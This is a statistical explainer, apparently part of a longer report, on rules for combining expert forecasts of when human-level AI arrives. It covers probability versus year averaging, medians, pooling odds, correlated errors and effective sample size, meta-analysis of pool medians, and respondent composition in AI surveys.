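The **logarithmic pool of densities** applies the same idea to the probability of each individual date. With f for the height of the density (the bell-shaped version of the curve) and c for a constant that brings the total back to 100%, the formula is

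f(t) = c × f₁(t)^w₁ × … × fₙ(t)^wₙ

For normal curves the result is also normal, but the narrower curve has more influence on its centre. The variances here are 25 and 100, so the early forecast counts four times as much as the late one and the centre is 2039, even though the nominal weights are equal. If the late forecaster had given a standard deviation of 2.5 years instead of 10, the centre would have been 2051, with no change in anyone's best guess. Averaging years would have given 2045 in both cases.

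Whether such influence is deserved depends on where the confidence comes from. Neyman imagines a monster under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, sees nothing, and gives it a 0.04% chance, splitting the rest equally between the other two. Another expert does the same with the second bed. Averaging the probabilities gives the third bed only 50%, while the logarithmic pool gives it about 95%, which is clearly better. An AI researcher who gives almost no chance to any date before 2040 has made no comparable observation to rule those dates out.

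The logarithmic pool of densities also has the drawback that it may not preserve agreement among forecasters. If they all give a 10% chance by 2030, the combined curve may give a different figure, depending on how each person spread that 10% over the years. The other five rules all return 10%.

The **median curve** takes the middle probability at each year. Carla and her four colleagues give probabilities of 83%, 70%, 55%, 34% and 8% by 2042, so the median curve is at 55% for that year. **Trimming** drops the few highest and few lowest values at each year and averages the rest. The table compares both with the plain average of the five.

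| Rule | By 2030 | By 2042 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all five | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Average without the highest and lowest | 8% | 53% | 95% |
| Median | 10% | 55% | 96% |

The median curve here is Carla's. It reaches 90% in 2070, thirty years before the average does, because Eva's late dates do not delay it.

With an odd number of curves, taking the median probability at each year gives the same answer as taking the median year at each probability. If three or more of the five people give at least 50% by 2040, the median probability for 2040 is at least 50% and the median of their 50% dates is 2040 or earlier; otherwise, neither is true. Adamczewski suspected this equivalence was a theorem, and *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* proves it under certain conditions. With an even number of curves, the two methods can give different answers. For the early and late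 forecasts, the midpoint of the probabilities gives 2041.7 and the midpoint of the years gives 2045. With 1,714 curves, the two in the middle are so close together that the difference hardly matters.

### Where the width comes from

The variance of an averaged curve combines the forecasters' own uncertainty (the average of their variances) with their disagreement (the variance of their means). In the two-curve example, the individual variances of 25 and 100 average 62.5. The means lie 10 years on either side of 2045, which adds 100. The total variance is therefore 162.5, with 62% of it due to disagreement, and the standard deviation is 12.7 years.

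Averaging years gives an interval whose width doesn't reflect how far apart the two medians are. The combined standard deviation is the average of 5 and 10, so the variance is only 56. If the late forecaster's median moved from 2055 to 2155, the combined median would move to 2095, but the interval would be no wider. The logarithmic pool's variance would also stay at 40.

*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) shows that averaging probabilities and averaging years always give the same mean, and that averaging years always gives a lower variance. In the example, both means are 2045. The median of the averaged probabilities is earlier only because that distribution is skewed.

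The rule's effect on real forecasts therefore depends on how much of the variance is disagreement. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) measured this for economic forecasts in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They asked economists and other groups for 10%, 50% and 90% points, fitted a distribution to each person's answers, and averaged the distributions. They also split the variance by how fast AI progresses. Adding up those parts gives the following for economists.

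| Forecast quantity | Uncertainty within forecasters | Disagreement between forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2030 | 84% | 16% |
| GDP growth, 2050 | 80% | 20% |
| Labour force participation, 2030 | 88% | 12% |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 60% | 40% |

Removing the disagreement would shrink the standard deviation for GDP growth in 2030 from 1.49 percentage points to about 1.37, which few readers would notice. For labour force participation in 2050, it would shrink the standard deviation by more than a fifth. The exact shares due to disagreement are uncertain because Karger and colleagues dropped answers that they couldn't reconcile with the same person's scenario probabilities, but the share was larger for 2050 than for 2030 on all five quantities for which they report economists' results.

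Forecasts of human-level AI are long-range and differ widely, so the choice of combining rule should matter more for them than for forecasts of next year's inflation.

Variance in years is a poor measure for ESPAI, where a few enormous answers would swamp everything else. An analyst can split the uncertainty about a single year instead. If P is the average of the individual probabilities pᵢ, then

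P(1 − P) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ

For the five forecasters and the year 2042, this is 0.25 = 0.18 + 0.07, so disagreement accounts for about 28% of the uncertainty.

### Averaging published intervals

Many people combine forecasts without choosing a rule. They take the intervals from several publications and average the lower ends and the upper ends. The early forecast's 80% interval is 2028.6–2041.4 and the late one's is 2042.2–2067.8, so this method gives 2035.4–2054.6. The ends of these intervals are the forecasts' 10% and 90% points, so averaging them is the same as averaging years.

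Calling the result an 80% range would be wrong, because it holds only 46% of the forecasters' probability on average. The early forecast puts about 47% of its probability inside the range and the late one about 46%. Most of the rest lies before 2035 in the early forecast and after 2055 in the late one.

### The mean and the median in the ESPAI data

Grace and colleagues averaged probabilities across respondents, while Adamczewski used the median. He also merged the answers about HLMI with those about FAOL, so the difference between his headline dates and theirs reflects both the combining rule and the change in question.

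The table's first, second and last rows come from Adamczewski, whose reconstruction of the original method puts the 50% date for FAOL in 2110 instead of the published 2116. The third row is a rough calculation. It gives both questions equal weight and uses straight lines to join the published 10% points and the points in the first two rows.

| Questions | Rule | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
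| HLMI | Averaging probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | Averaging probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both | Averaging probabilities | About 2037 | About 2080 | Well after 2110 |
| Both | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Merging the questions moves the 50% date from 2047 to about 2080. Switching to the median then moves it about seven years earlier, so the later headline date comes entirely from the merging. Adamczewski also notes that his method and the original one give very similar 50% dates for each question on its own.

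The rule has a larger effect on the rest of the curve. With both questions merged, taking the median instead of the mean moves the 20% date from about 2037 to 2048. The median curve passes 80% in 2103, while the mean curve has reached only about 65% in 2110. Adamczewski's range of 2048 to 2103 is narrower than the original HLMI range of 2031 to 2110 because he used the median. Merging the questions alone would have widened the range, and his more flexible curves hardly changed it.

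For HLMI, FAOL and each of the four occupations he charted, he found that the median curve starts below the mean curve and later overtakes it. In the FAOL answers for 2040 and 2060, the mean is higher because a large majority of respondents give very low probabilities and a minority give high ones. For 2080 and 2100, the answers cluster near 0% and near 100%. For 2500, most respondents are almost certain that FAOL will have arrived, and a doubtful minority pulls the mean below the median.

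The median can misrepresent a population divided like this. If 55% of people give nearly 0% and 45% give nearly 100%, the median is near zero and the mean is about 45%. If 10% of all the people switch from nearly 0% to nearly 100%, the median jumps to nearly 100% while the mean rises to about 55%. The median curve can therefore look confident even when opinion is almost evenly split. HLMI answers are less polarised, so this matters less for the HLMI curve.

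Adamczewski rates his confidence that the median is an improvement as "very low". He chose it because it gives the same result whether it is applied to years or to probabilities, which is convenient but isn't evidence that it is more accurate. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews half a century of research from other fields and finds little consensus on whether the mean or the median of single-number forecasts is more accurate. One study it cites favours trimming when the forecasts vary a lot.

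### Very large years, zeros and ones

Averaging years works for two normal curves but fails badly for ESPAI's individual answers. For HLMI, the mean was 1,310 years and the median was 20. For FAOL, even the 10% answers had a mean of about 508,000 years and a median of 40. Answers can't be below zero years but have no upper limit, so large errors and extreme views raise the mean. In an average of 1,714 answers, a single "never", entered as 100 million years, adds about 58,000 years.

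The geometric mean of years reduces the effect of large answers. For 10 and 1,000 years it gives 100, compared with an ordinary mean of 505. But one answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero. Adamczewski looked for a workable way to combine years and ended up with only the median.

Averaging years still causes a milder problem when an analyst combines a few pools that have no answers as extreme as 100 million years. LEAP's converted curve never exceeds 80%, so the average has no dates for higher probabilities. Averaging probabilities avoids this problem because every curve has a probability for every year.

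The geometric mean of odds fails when any respondent answers 0% or 100%. A probability of 0% has odds of zero, which makes the whole product zero, so one respondent who rules out HLMI by 2040 sets the combined probability for 2040 to 0%, whatever the others answer. A single answer of 100% sets it to 100%, and the result is undefined if both occur.

Respondents often gave 0% or 100%. When AI Impacts asked for the chance of HLMI within 10 years, at least 15% of those asked gave 0%. More than a quarter of those asked about retail salespeople gave 100% for 2073. In nearly every year, many of the fitted curves are also indistinguishable from 0 or 1. Rounding affects the two extremes unequally, because computers can store a number as small as 10⁻¹⁸ but round 1 − 10⁻¹⁸ to exactly 1.

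One remedy is to winsorize, which means replacing extreme values with less extreme ones before combining them. Suppose one person gives 0% and another gives 50%. With the geometric mean of odds, raising the zero to 0.1% gives a combined probability of 3%, raising it to 1% gives 9%, and raising it to 10% gives 25%, so the result depends heavily on the limit the analyst chooses. The last figure is also the plain average of 0% and 50%. Adamczewski found something similar in the ESPAI data, where averaged probabilities roughly matched the geometric mean of odds with limits of about 10% and 90%. He considers those limits extreme, since the survey itself asked for 10% and 90% dates.

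### Are averaged probabilities too wide?

The main theoretical objection to averaging probabilities comes from work on calibration. An analyst can check a forecaster's calibration on a long series of settled questions by noting the percentile of the forecaster's curve at which each true answer fell. For a calibrated forecaster, these percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 100. Too many lie near the ends if the curves are too narrow, and too many lie near the middle if the curves are too wide.

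When the analyst averages the probabilities from several curves, the true date's percentile on the combined curve is the average of its percentiles on the individual curves. Averages vary less than the numbers that go into them unless those numbers always move together, so the combined percentiles bunch towards the middle. Gneiting and Ranjan use this argument to prove that averaging the probabilities of calibrated forecasters who differ from one another produces a curve that is too wide. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) adds that the excess width grows as the forecasters disagree more, and proves that averaging years has the same fault to a lesser degree.

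The same mechanism helps when forecasters are overconfident. Gneiting and Ranjan think it helps to explain why averaging probabilities works well in practice, where individual forecasts are often too narrow. The table shows how often an 80% interval contains the truth in an example with two forecasters. Each forecaster draws a normal curve for every question, and their central dates miss the truth by independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 10 years. Both forecasters claim a standard deviation of 10 years in the first row and only 5 in the second.

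| Forecasters | Each forecaster alone | Averaging years | Averaging probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 80% | 93% | 96% |
| Twice as confident as they should be | 48% | 64% | 80% |

Averaging years gives coverage closer to 80% than averaging probabilities does when the forecasters are calibrated. For the overconfident pair, averaging probabilities happens to give the right coverage, while averaging years leaves the interval much too narrow.

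Both rows assume that the two forecasters' errors are unrelated. If the forecasters always made the same error, their curves would be identical, neither rule would change the width, and an overconfident pair would be right 48% of the time under either rule. Averaging probabilities corrects for overconfidence only to the extent that the overconfident forecasters disagree, and AI researchers rely on many of the same papers and assumptions.

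Empirical studies disagree about whether to average quantiles, the counterpart of averaging years, or probabilities. Using forecasts of growth and inflation from the American Survey of Professional Forecasters, Lichtendahl and colleagues found that averaging quantiles gave better results, whether averaging probabilities produced distributions that were too wide or too narrow. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* examines 49 studies of expert judgement. In these, averaging quantiles gave the most precise combined forecasts but made them less statistically accurate. A test at the 5% level would reject their statistical accuracy in 28 of the 49 studies, when chance alone would account for two or three.

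Timeline forecasts look more like the expert studies. Professional economic forecasters predict the same quantities every quarter and soon find out how wrong they were, but people forecasting human-level AI can't get that feedback. ESPAI's respondents also disagree so sharply that some are probably far too confident. This disagreement supports the wider rule only weakly, because part of it comes from the wording of the questions.

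*Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) proposes averaging the curves along a slanted line, a compromise between averaging probabilities (vertically on a chart) and averaging years (horizontally). Other methods average the probabilities and then stretch or squeeze the result. An analyst with many settled questions can choose the angle or the amount of stretching that would have worked best on them. For human-level AI there are no settled questions, so the choice would be a guess.

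The evidence for pooling odds comes mostly from questions whose answers are now known. Neyman reports that logarithmic pooling typically does better than averaging probabilities on real-world data, and that extremizing, which pushes the combined forecast further from the starting belief, improves the forecast again. His example is a coin of unknown bias. Two experts start at 50% for heads, and each sees one flip come up heads and moves to 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the right combined answer is 2/3. If they saw different flips, it is 3/4, because there is twice as much evidence.

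Extremizing requires a starting belief, and people disagree about that too for AI timelines. Suppose the combined probability of HLMI by some year is 30%, and the analyst doubles its distance from the starting belief in log-odds, a factor Neyman cites as having worked well on other questions. The result is 16% if the starting belief is 50%, but 62% if it is 10%. There is also little reason to extremize forecasts from researchers who rely on much the same evidence, because they resemble the experts who saw the same flip.

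### Which rule for which purpose

**Averaging probabilities** is the right rule for summarizing what a group believes, including its disagreement. The combined figure for a given year is the probability that a randomly chosen respondent would give on average. Karger and colleagues used it for this reason, since a rule designed for calibration would have hidden the disagreement they wanted to measure. They noted that it isn't necessarily the most accurate way to forecast.

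The **median curve** is suited to describing the typical respondent, ideally with a band showing the middle half of the curves. An analyst should first check whether the answers form two clusters, because if they do, there is no typical respondent.

Averaging probabilities is the better default for estimating the arrival date itself from a few pools. It can handle curves that never reach 100%, and its wider intervals offer some protection against overconfidence that nobody can measure. Averaging years is a useful check at probability levels that every curve reaches. If it gives 2035–2055 where averaging probabilities gives 2031–2063, readers can see how much of the wider interval comes from disagreement between the pools.

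**Averaging years** makes more sense as the main rule when the curves are repeated measurements of nearly the same thing, such as several recent readings of one Metaculus question. The differences between them are then mostly noise, and there is no reason to add it to the forecasters' own uncertainty.

The **geometric mean of odds** is best reserved for a single yes/no question, such as whether HLMI will arrive by 2030, answered by a few careful forecasters who all avoid 0% and 100%. The **logarithmic pool of densities** is hard to recommend for timelines because it gives the most influence to whoever claims the most certainty. **Trimming** is reasonable when some answers are probably mistakes, such as calendar years entered where the question asked for a number of years. The analyst should decide how many answers to drop before seeing the combined date, and drop the same number from each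 end, since removing only the latest dates would make human-level AI look closer.

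## How much weight the number of respondents should carry

An obvious way to weight forecasts in an average is by the number of people behind each one. AI Impacts analysed answers from 1,580 researchers in the newest round of ESPAI, while an expert panel might have 30 members. Weighting by headcount would give the survey 98% of the weight and the panel 2%, so leaving the panel out would hardly change the result. That makes sense if a forecast's error keeps shrinking as more people answer, but part of the error stays the same size however many people take part.

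### What size does to one median

A randomly chosen respondent has an even chance of answering below the population's median. The number of respondents who do so behaves like the number of heads in n coin tosses, which averages n/2 and has a standard deviation of √n/2. Once an analyst has sorted the answers from earliest to latest, an approximate 95% sampling interval for the population's median therefore runs between the answers at positions

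n/2 ± 0.98√n

Ialongo (2018), in *Confidence interval for quantiles and percentiles*, gives the general version for any quantile q, nq ± 1.96√(nq(1 − q)), and considers it usable from about 20 respondents. He tested it on simulated samples of 20, 60 and 120. The intervals covered the median well even when the data had a long right tail, as timeline answers do. They covered the 2.5% and 97.5% points of strongly skewed data badly, so we can learn little from a small panel about the most extreme views in its population.

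We can convert positions into years only if we know how many answers lie close to the median. The table shows the interval for two invented cases, one in which 3% of respondents name each year around the median and one in which 1% do.

| Respondents | Interval in percentiles of the answers | If 3% name each year | If 1% name each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 30th to 70th | ± 6.5 years | ± 20 years |
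| 100 | 40th to 60th | ± 3.3 years | ± 10 years |
| 1,580 | 47.5th to 52.5th | ± 0.8 years | ± 2.5 years |

The same calculation gives the standard error of a median:

standard error = 1 / (2 f(m) √n)

The share of a sample that answers below the population's median has a standard error of 1/(2√n), where n is the number of respondents. Dividing this by f(m), the density of answers at the median m in share of respondents per year, converts the error into years. A hundred people whose answers are close together can therefore locate their population's median more precisely than a few hundred whose answers are far apart.

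The number of respondents alone doesn't make a median earlier or later. With an odd number of respondents, the sample's median is equally likely to fall before or after the population's median, whether 25 people answered or 1,581. If a small panel's median is 2035 and a large survey's is 2045, chance may explain some of the gap, and the rest comes from who answered and what the organisers asked.

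### Answers heaped on round numbers

The standard error formula assumes that answers spread smoothly over the years, but people tend to give round numbers. In Adamczewski's tables of the raw 2023 answers, the 15th, 50th and 85th percentiles for the number of years until a 50% chance of HLMI are 7, 20 and 50. For a 90% chance they are 15, 50 and 100.

About 857 people, half of those asked about HLMI, answered in this format, so the sampling interval runs from about the 47th to the 53rd percentile. Suppose 15% of them wrote exactly "20", filling the 43rd to the 58th percentile. Both ends of the interval are then 20 years, so its width is zero. A bootstrap doesn't help, because almost every resample also has a median of 20. The formula fails too, because the density is infinite at 20 and close to zero at 19.

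A zero-width interval shows only that the population's median answer is probably also "20". Many respondents who answered 20 would have accepted 18 or 22. One remedy is to spread these answers over the range that people might round to 20, such as 17.5 to 22.5 years. That gives a density of 3% per year and a standard error of 0.6 years. Heaping can also hide changes of opinion between two surveys, because the median stays at 20 as views drift, then jumps to 15 or 25.

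ESPAI's headline dates mostly avoid this problem because they come from an averaged curve. The standard error of the year in which such a curve crosses 50% is roughly

s / (g √n)

where s is the standard deviation of the respondents' probabilities for that year and g is the slope of the curve. When AI Impacts asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, the answers from the 15th to the 85th percentile ran from 4% to 75%, which suggests an s of about 34 percentage points. The averaged curve rises by roughly one point a year around 2047. With 1,714 respondents, the standard error is about 0.8 years, so the sampling interval extends about a year and a half on each side of 2047.

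### Errors that respondents share

In 1906, Francis Galton collected 787 guesses of an ox's weight at a competition. Wang and colleagues recount in their review that the median guess was within nine pounds of the truth, as guesses that were too high offset those that were too low. They warn that forecasters' errors rarely cancel out so well, because forecasters tend to use overlapping information and similar methods. Adding more respondents does not correct an error they all share.

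Let σ² be the variance of one respondent's error and r the average correlation between two respondents' errors. The average of n answers then has an error variance of

σ² [1 + (n − 1) r] / n

With no correlation this would be σ²/n. The n respondents therefore carry as much information as a smaller number of independent ones:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

As n grows, the effective size approaches 1/r but never exceeds it. At r = 0.1, the limit is 10 people. The derivation is for averages, but an error that shifts everyone's answer shifts the median by the same amount.

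Clemen and Winkler (1985) established the general result, in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. They found the upper limits on precision to be "remarkably low". The formula above is theirs for equally correlated experts, and Broomell and Budescu (2009) restate it in *Why Are Experts Correlated?* Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) call the result surprising in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, because one more correlated expert usually adds very little.

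The next table applies the formula to the survey of 1,580 and the panel of 30. The weights are proportional to effective size, and the calculation assumes that the two groups' errors are unrelated.

| Correlation r within each group | Effective size of the survey | Effective size of the panel | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,580 | 30 | 98 to 2 |
| 0.01 | 94 | 23 | 80 to 20 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 7.7 | 56 to 44 |
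| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 51 to 49 |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to detect in most data, removes most of the survey's advantage. At r = 0.1, doubling the survey to 3,160 people would raise its effective size from 9.94 to 9.97. Adding the panel of 30 instead would raise the total to 17.6. Money for more interviews would therefore be better spent on a different group of people or a differently designed survey.

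For economic forecasts, the correlation between forecasters' errors is far higher than 0.1. *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (Diebold, Mora and Shin, 2025) analysed the American Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1968 to 2023 and found correlations of 0.80 to 0.84 for growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation. For growth in the next quarter, averaging five forecasts cut the mean squared error by 16% compared with a single forecast, and averaging fifteen cut it by 18.5%. For inflation, the reductions were 34% and 39%. Most of the gain came from the first five to ten forecasters.

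Diebold and colleagues also prove that the formula doesn't require every pair of forecasters to be equally correlated. For groups of a given size drawn at random, the formula gives the exact average squared error when r is calculated from the average covariance and the average variance. So the formula can still be useful for a timeline survey that contains clusters of like-minded people.

Metaculus describes a similar pattern in an earlier analysis of its yes/no questions, which estimated that doubling the number of forecasters would lower the average Brier score by 0.012. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, so a person who always says 50% gets 0.25. The analyst concluded that, in practice, ten forecasters are not much less reliable than thirty. Questions with few forecasters may also have been harder, in which case the number of forecasters matters even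 less than he estimated.

### Why nobody knows r for human-level AI

Calculating the correlation between forecast errors requires knowing the actual outcomes. Diebold and colleagues had more than fifty years of quarterly outcomes, but there are none for HLMI.

The spread of the answers doesn't determine r either. People's answers differ only because of the errors they don't share, so the variance of the answers is σ²(1 − r). If the answers have a standard deviation of 15 years, that is consistent with a shared error whose standard deviation is 5 years (r = 0.1), 15 years (r = 0.5) or 30 years (r = 0.8).

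In other fields, the correlation between forecasters varies widely. Broomell and Budescu report an average of 0.60 among thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine who forecast its advertising pages. They also cite 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. Some of these figures may overstate how much forecasters share errors, because estimates also correlate when competent people track the same truth. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, examined expert panels that had answered questions with known answers and found only modest dependence between experts in how close their medians came to the truth.

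ESPAI's two question formats, with their 50% dates of 2040 and 2057, provide a rough estimate of one part of the shared error. Each half of the sample has a sampling error of only a year or so. If we treat the effects of the two formats as random draws from the effects that different wordings might have, the 17-year gap implies a standard deviation of about 12 years. The individual answers in years, judged by the range from the 15th to the 85th percentile, have a standard deviation of about 21. The wording alone would then produce a correlation of

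12² / (12² + 21²) ≈ 0.25

This estimate is crude because it uses a single gap and skewed answers, and it leaves out any mistake that the whole profession makes under both wordings. It still suggests that 0.1 is not too high.

A low r can be a sign of careless answers. In Broomell and Budescu's model, experts' opinions correlate more when they rely on the same cues and weight them similarly, and less when their judgments contain more random error. A survey of people who answer carelessly could therefore have a lower r, and so a larger effective size, than a survey of careful people. The careless answers would also have a larger σ², but the effective size doesn't take that into account.

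### A meta-analysis of two medians

An analyst could borrow the methods medical researchers have long used to combine results from studies of different sizes. In an example with invented dates, the survey of 1,580 has a median of 2045 with a standard error of 1 year, and the panel of 30 has a median of 2035 with a standard error of 3 years.

The simplest approach is inverse-variance weighting, also called a fixed-effect analysis. *One-sample aggregate data meta-analysis of medians* (McGrath, Zhao and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard formulas. Each study gets a weight w equal to 1 divided by its squared standard error, and the combined result has a standard error of √(1/Σw). The survey's weight is 1 and the panel's is 1/9, so they get 90% and 10% of the total. The combined median is 2044, with a standard error of 0.95 years and a 95% interval from 2042 to 2046.

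This method assumes that both groups are estimating the same number and differ only by chance. The standard error of the gap between them is √(1 + 9), or about 3.2 years, and the gap of 10 years is more than three times that. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 600 tries.

Inverse-variance weighting also gives more weight to groups whose members agree, because the median's standard error is smaller when a larger share of answers falls near it. If the 30 panelists had discussed the question and each year around 2035 had drawn 20% of their answers, their standard error would fall to about 0.46 years. They would then get 83% of the weight when combined with 1,580 researchers. Cooke found that agreement among experts doesn't predict how well a panel performs.

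A random-effects analysis allows the groups to have different true medians. It adds a between-pool variance, written τ², to each squared standard error before calculating the weights. DerSimonian and Laird, the statisticians behind the most common version, estimate it from k pools as

τ² = [Q − (k − 1)] / [Σw − Σw²/Σw]

where Q is the sum of w × (pool median − fixed-effect median)². In the example, Q is 1 × 1² + 1/9 × 9², or 10, and the denominator is 0.2, so τ² = (10 − 1)/0.2 = 45. With only two pools, the formula reduces to half of the squared gap after subtracting both sampling variances: (100 − 1 − 9)/2.

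The new weights are 1/(1 + 45) for the survey and 1/(9 + 45) for the panel, which normalize to 54% and 46%. The combined median is 2040.4, with a standard error of 5.0 years and a 95% interval from about 2031 to 2050. The weights are nearly equal because the difference between the pools is so large that the sampling errors hardly matter.

The interval from 2031 to 2050 describes uncertainty about the average median across all the pools of respondents that someone might have assembled in a similar way. It leaves out the respondents' own uncertainty about the arrival date, so it is not a forecast interval, although its plausible width makes it easy to mistake for one. An analyst can combine the full probability curves using the weights of 54 and 46, and the forecast interval has to come from that combined curve.

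Even as a statement about pools, the interval is too narrow, because two pools are far too few to estimate τ². If the true τ² were 45, the two medians would be so close in about a quarter of such pairs that the method would set τ² to zero and return to the fixed-effect weights. In one pair out of ten, it would estimate a τ² of 130 or more. Given the observed gap of 10 years and assuming normal distributions, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation between pools runs from about 2 years to more than 200. With a third pool, the interval would run from half the estimated standard deviation to six times it, if the sampling errors are negligible.

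One standard correction for the small number of pools is to replace the multiplier of 1.96 with one from Student's t distribution, which is 12.7 for two pools. This gives an interval from 1977 to 2104, which more fairly represents what we can infer from two medians about the whole population of possible surveys.

### Methods made for medians

Inverse-variance weighting needs a standard error for each median, and few publications report one. McGrath and colleagues point out that the standard error is also hard to estimate from published quantiles, because it depends on the shape of the underlying distribution. They propose two methods that don't need one.

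One method takes the median of the pools' medians and gives every pool the same weight. Its approximate 95% interval runs between the quantiles of those medians at 1/2 ± 0.98/√k, where k is the number of pools. The other method takes a weighted median, with weights proportional to the number of respondents. In simulations with 15 or 50 studies each, these methods did better than converting medians into means first, particularly when the data were skewed or the studies differed a lot, both of which are true of timeline forecasts.

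They don't have 15 pools, though. With three or fewer, 0.98/√k is greater than a half, so the interval runs from the earliest median to the latest. Three medians all fall on the same side of the true median a quarter of the time, so the interval's real confidence level is 75% instead of 95%. With two medians, it is 50%. The full range reaches 95% only with six or more pools.

The weighted median has a different problem, which is that it always equals the largest pool's forecast when that pool holds more than half of the weight. If pools of 1,580, 200 and 30 people give 2045, 2038 and 2035, the weighted median is 2045, and it would still be 2045 if both smaller pools had given 2030.

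Statistical software makes later methods easy to apply. *metamedian* (2023) presents an R package that covers medians weighted equally or by sample size, and methods that first estimate each study's standard error. When some studies report means and others medians, all of these methods assume that the means equal the medians. For the 2023 ESPAI answers on HLMI, that would mean treating the mean of 1,310 years as if it were the median of 20.

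Such software can also produce wrong results from published quartiles. The usual conversion estimates a study's mean as the average of its 25%, 50% and 75% points, and its standard deviation as the distance between the outer two divided by about 1.35. LEAP's conditional years of 2039, 2050 and 2065 give a mean of 2051 and a standard deviation of 19 years. With an assumed 200 respondents, the standard error would be 1.4 years. But the formula requires the spread of different experts' answers, and those years describe the median expert's uncertainty. The 1.4 is therefore meaningless, although the output would not show that anything was wrong.

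### Four ways to set the weights

The table applies four simple rules to the same two pools. The combined median is the weighted mean of 2045 and 2035.

| Weights in proportion to | Survey of 1,580 | Panel of 30 | Combined median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of respondents | 98% | 2% | 2044.8 |
| Square root of the number | 88% | 12% | 2043.8 |
| Effective size, with r = 0.1 | 56% | 44% | 2040.6 |
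| Nothing (equal shares) | 50% | 50% | 2040.0 |

Weighting by the number of respondents is right when both pools are random samples of the same population and answered the same question. It then gives the same result as merging the answers into one file. It is also right when everyone in both pools shares the same large error. No weights can reduce that shared error, so they should be chosen to reduce the individual errors, and counting each person once does that best.

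Weighting by the square root of the number of respondents is a compromise that needs no estimate of r. However, the weight still grows without limit, so an online poll of 158,000 people would get 99% of the weight against the panel of 30, compared with 57% under effective size at r = 0.1. The rule has little theoretical basis, and its main advantage is that it gives a less extreme answer than weighting in proportion to the number of respondents.

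Effective size is the best rule when each pool has its own shared error, caused for instance by its question format or its way of recruiting people. Real pools probably have some errors of their own and some in common. The general formula for optimal weights, which Wang and colleagues trace to Bates and Granger's work in 1969, covers this case. For two pools with error variances v₁ and v₂ and a covariance c between their errors, the first pool's weight is

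(v₂ − c) / (v₁ + v₂ − 2c)

With r = 0.1 within each pool, the survey should get 56% of the weight if none of the error shared within a pool is common to both pools, 61% if half of it is, and 79% if nine tenths of it is. The survey should get 98% only if all of the shared error is common to both, which seems unlikely given how much ESPAI's dates change with question wording alone.

Equal shares need no estimates. Wang and colleagues describe a long record of simple averages matching or beating more elaborate weights that should be better in theory, which forecasters call the "forecast combination puzzle". This is partly because the optimal weights depend on variances and covariances that must be estimated, and errors in those estimates can reduce accuracy by more than the better weights improve it. For HLMI, there are no past errors from which to estimate these variances and covariances.

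Wrongly choosing equal shares also increases the error less than wrongly choosing head counts. With r = 0.1 again, if both pools have the same shared error, head counts are optimal, and equal shares make the typical error of the combined forecast only about 3.5% larger. If each pool has its own shared error, head counts make the typical error 30% larger than equal shares do.

Equal shares give tiny pools too much weight, because each would get half when combined with the survey of 1,580 respondents. Weighting by effective size at r = 0.1 gives a single commentator 9%, a group of three 20% and a group of nine 33%.

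When every pool has about 30 people or more, equal weights are a reasonable starting point, before any adjustment for expertise or accuracy. When some pools are smaller, weighting by effective size at r = 0.1 is better. Recalculating with weights proportional to the number of respondents shows how much the result depends on treating size as unimportant. If the combined median moves by several years, as it does here, the analyst should report both medians.

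Missing or doubtful head counts then make little difference to the effective size. At r = 0.1, LEAP's experts have an effective size of 9.2 if 100 of them answered the AGI question and 9.7 if 300 did. Metaculus's recency weights reduce 1,800 forecasters to the equivalent of about 160, which lowers the effective size only from 9.9 to 9.5. A prediction market has no usable head count, so its weight has to rest on a judgment about the contract and the money staked on it.

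## How respondents' backgrounds shift the median

Even when every pool of respondents gets the same weight, a survey's median depends on which kinds of people answered and in what proportions. Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013 shows this well because they reported each group's results separately. They asked when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and received 170 responses from four groups.

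| Group | Invited | Answered | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
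| The 100 most-cited authors in AI | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 549 | 170 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The 50% date for all respondents is 2040, the same as the AGI group's and eight to ten years earlier than any other group's. The AGI group, made up of people at the AGI conferences, was 20% of those invited but 42% of those who answered. Its members had chosen to work on general intelligence, and Müller and Bostrom had hosted them in Oxford and announced the poll there.

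The next table averages the four 50% dates with three sets of weights.

| Weights in proportion to | AGI group's share | Average of the four dates |
|---|---|---|
| Number who answered | 42% | 2045 |
| Nothing (equal shares) | 25% | 2047 |
| Number invited | 20% | 2048 |

Even weighting the group medians by the number who answered gives 2045, five years later than the published median, because the median of all the answers is not an average of the group medians. If 60% of the AGI group and 43% of everyone else answered 2040 or earlier, together they would make up half of the 170 respondents. Many people in the AGI group must have answered exactly 2040, their group's median. Otherwise only half of the group would have answered 2040 or earlier, and the combined median would have been later.

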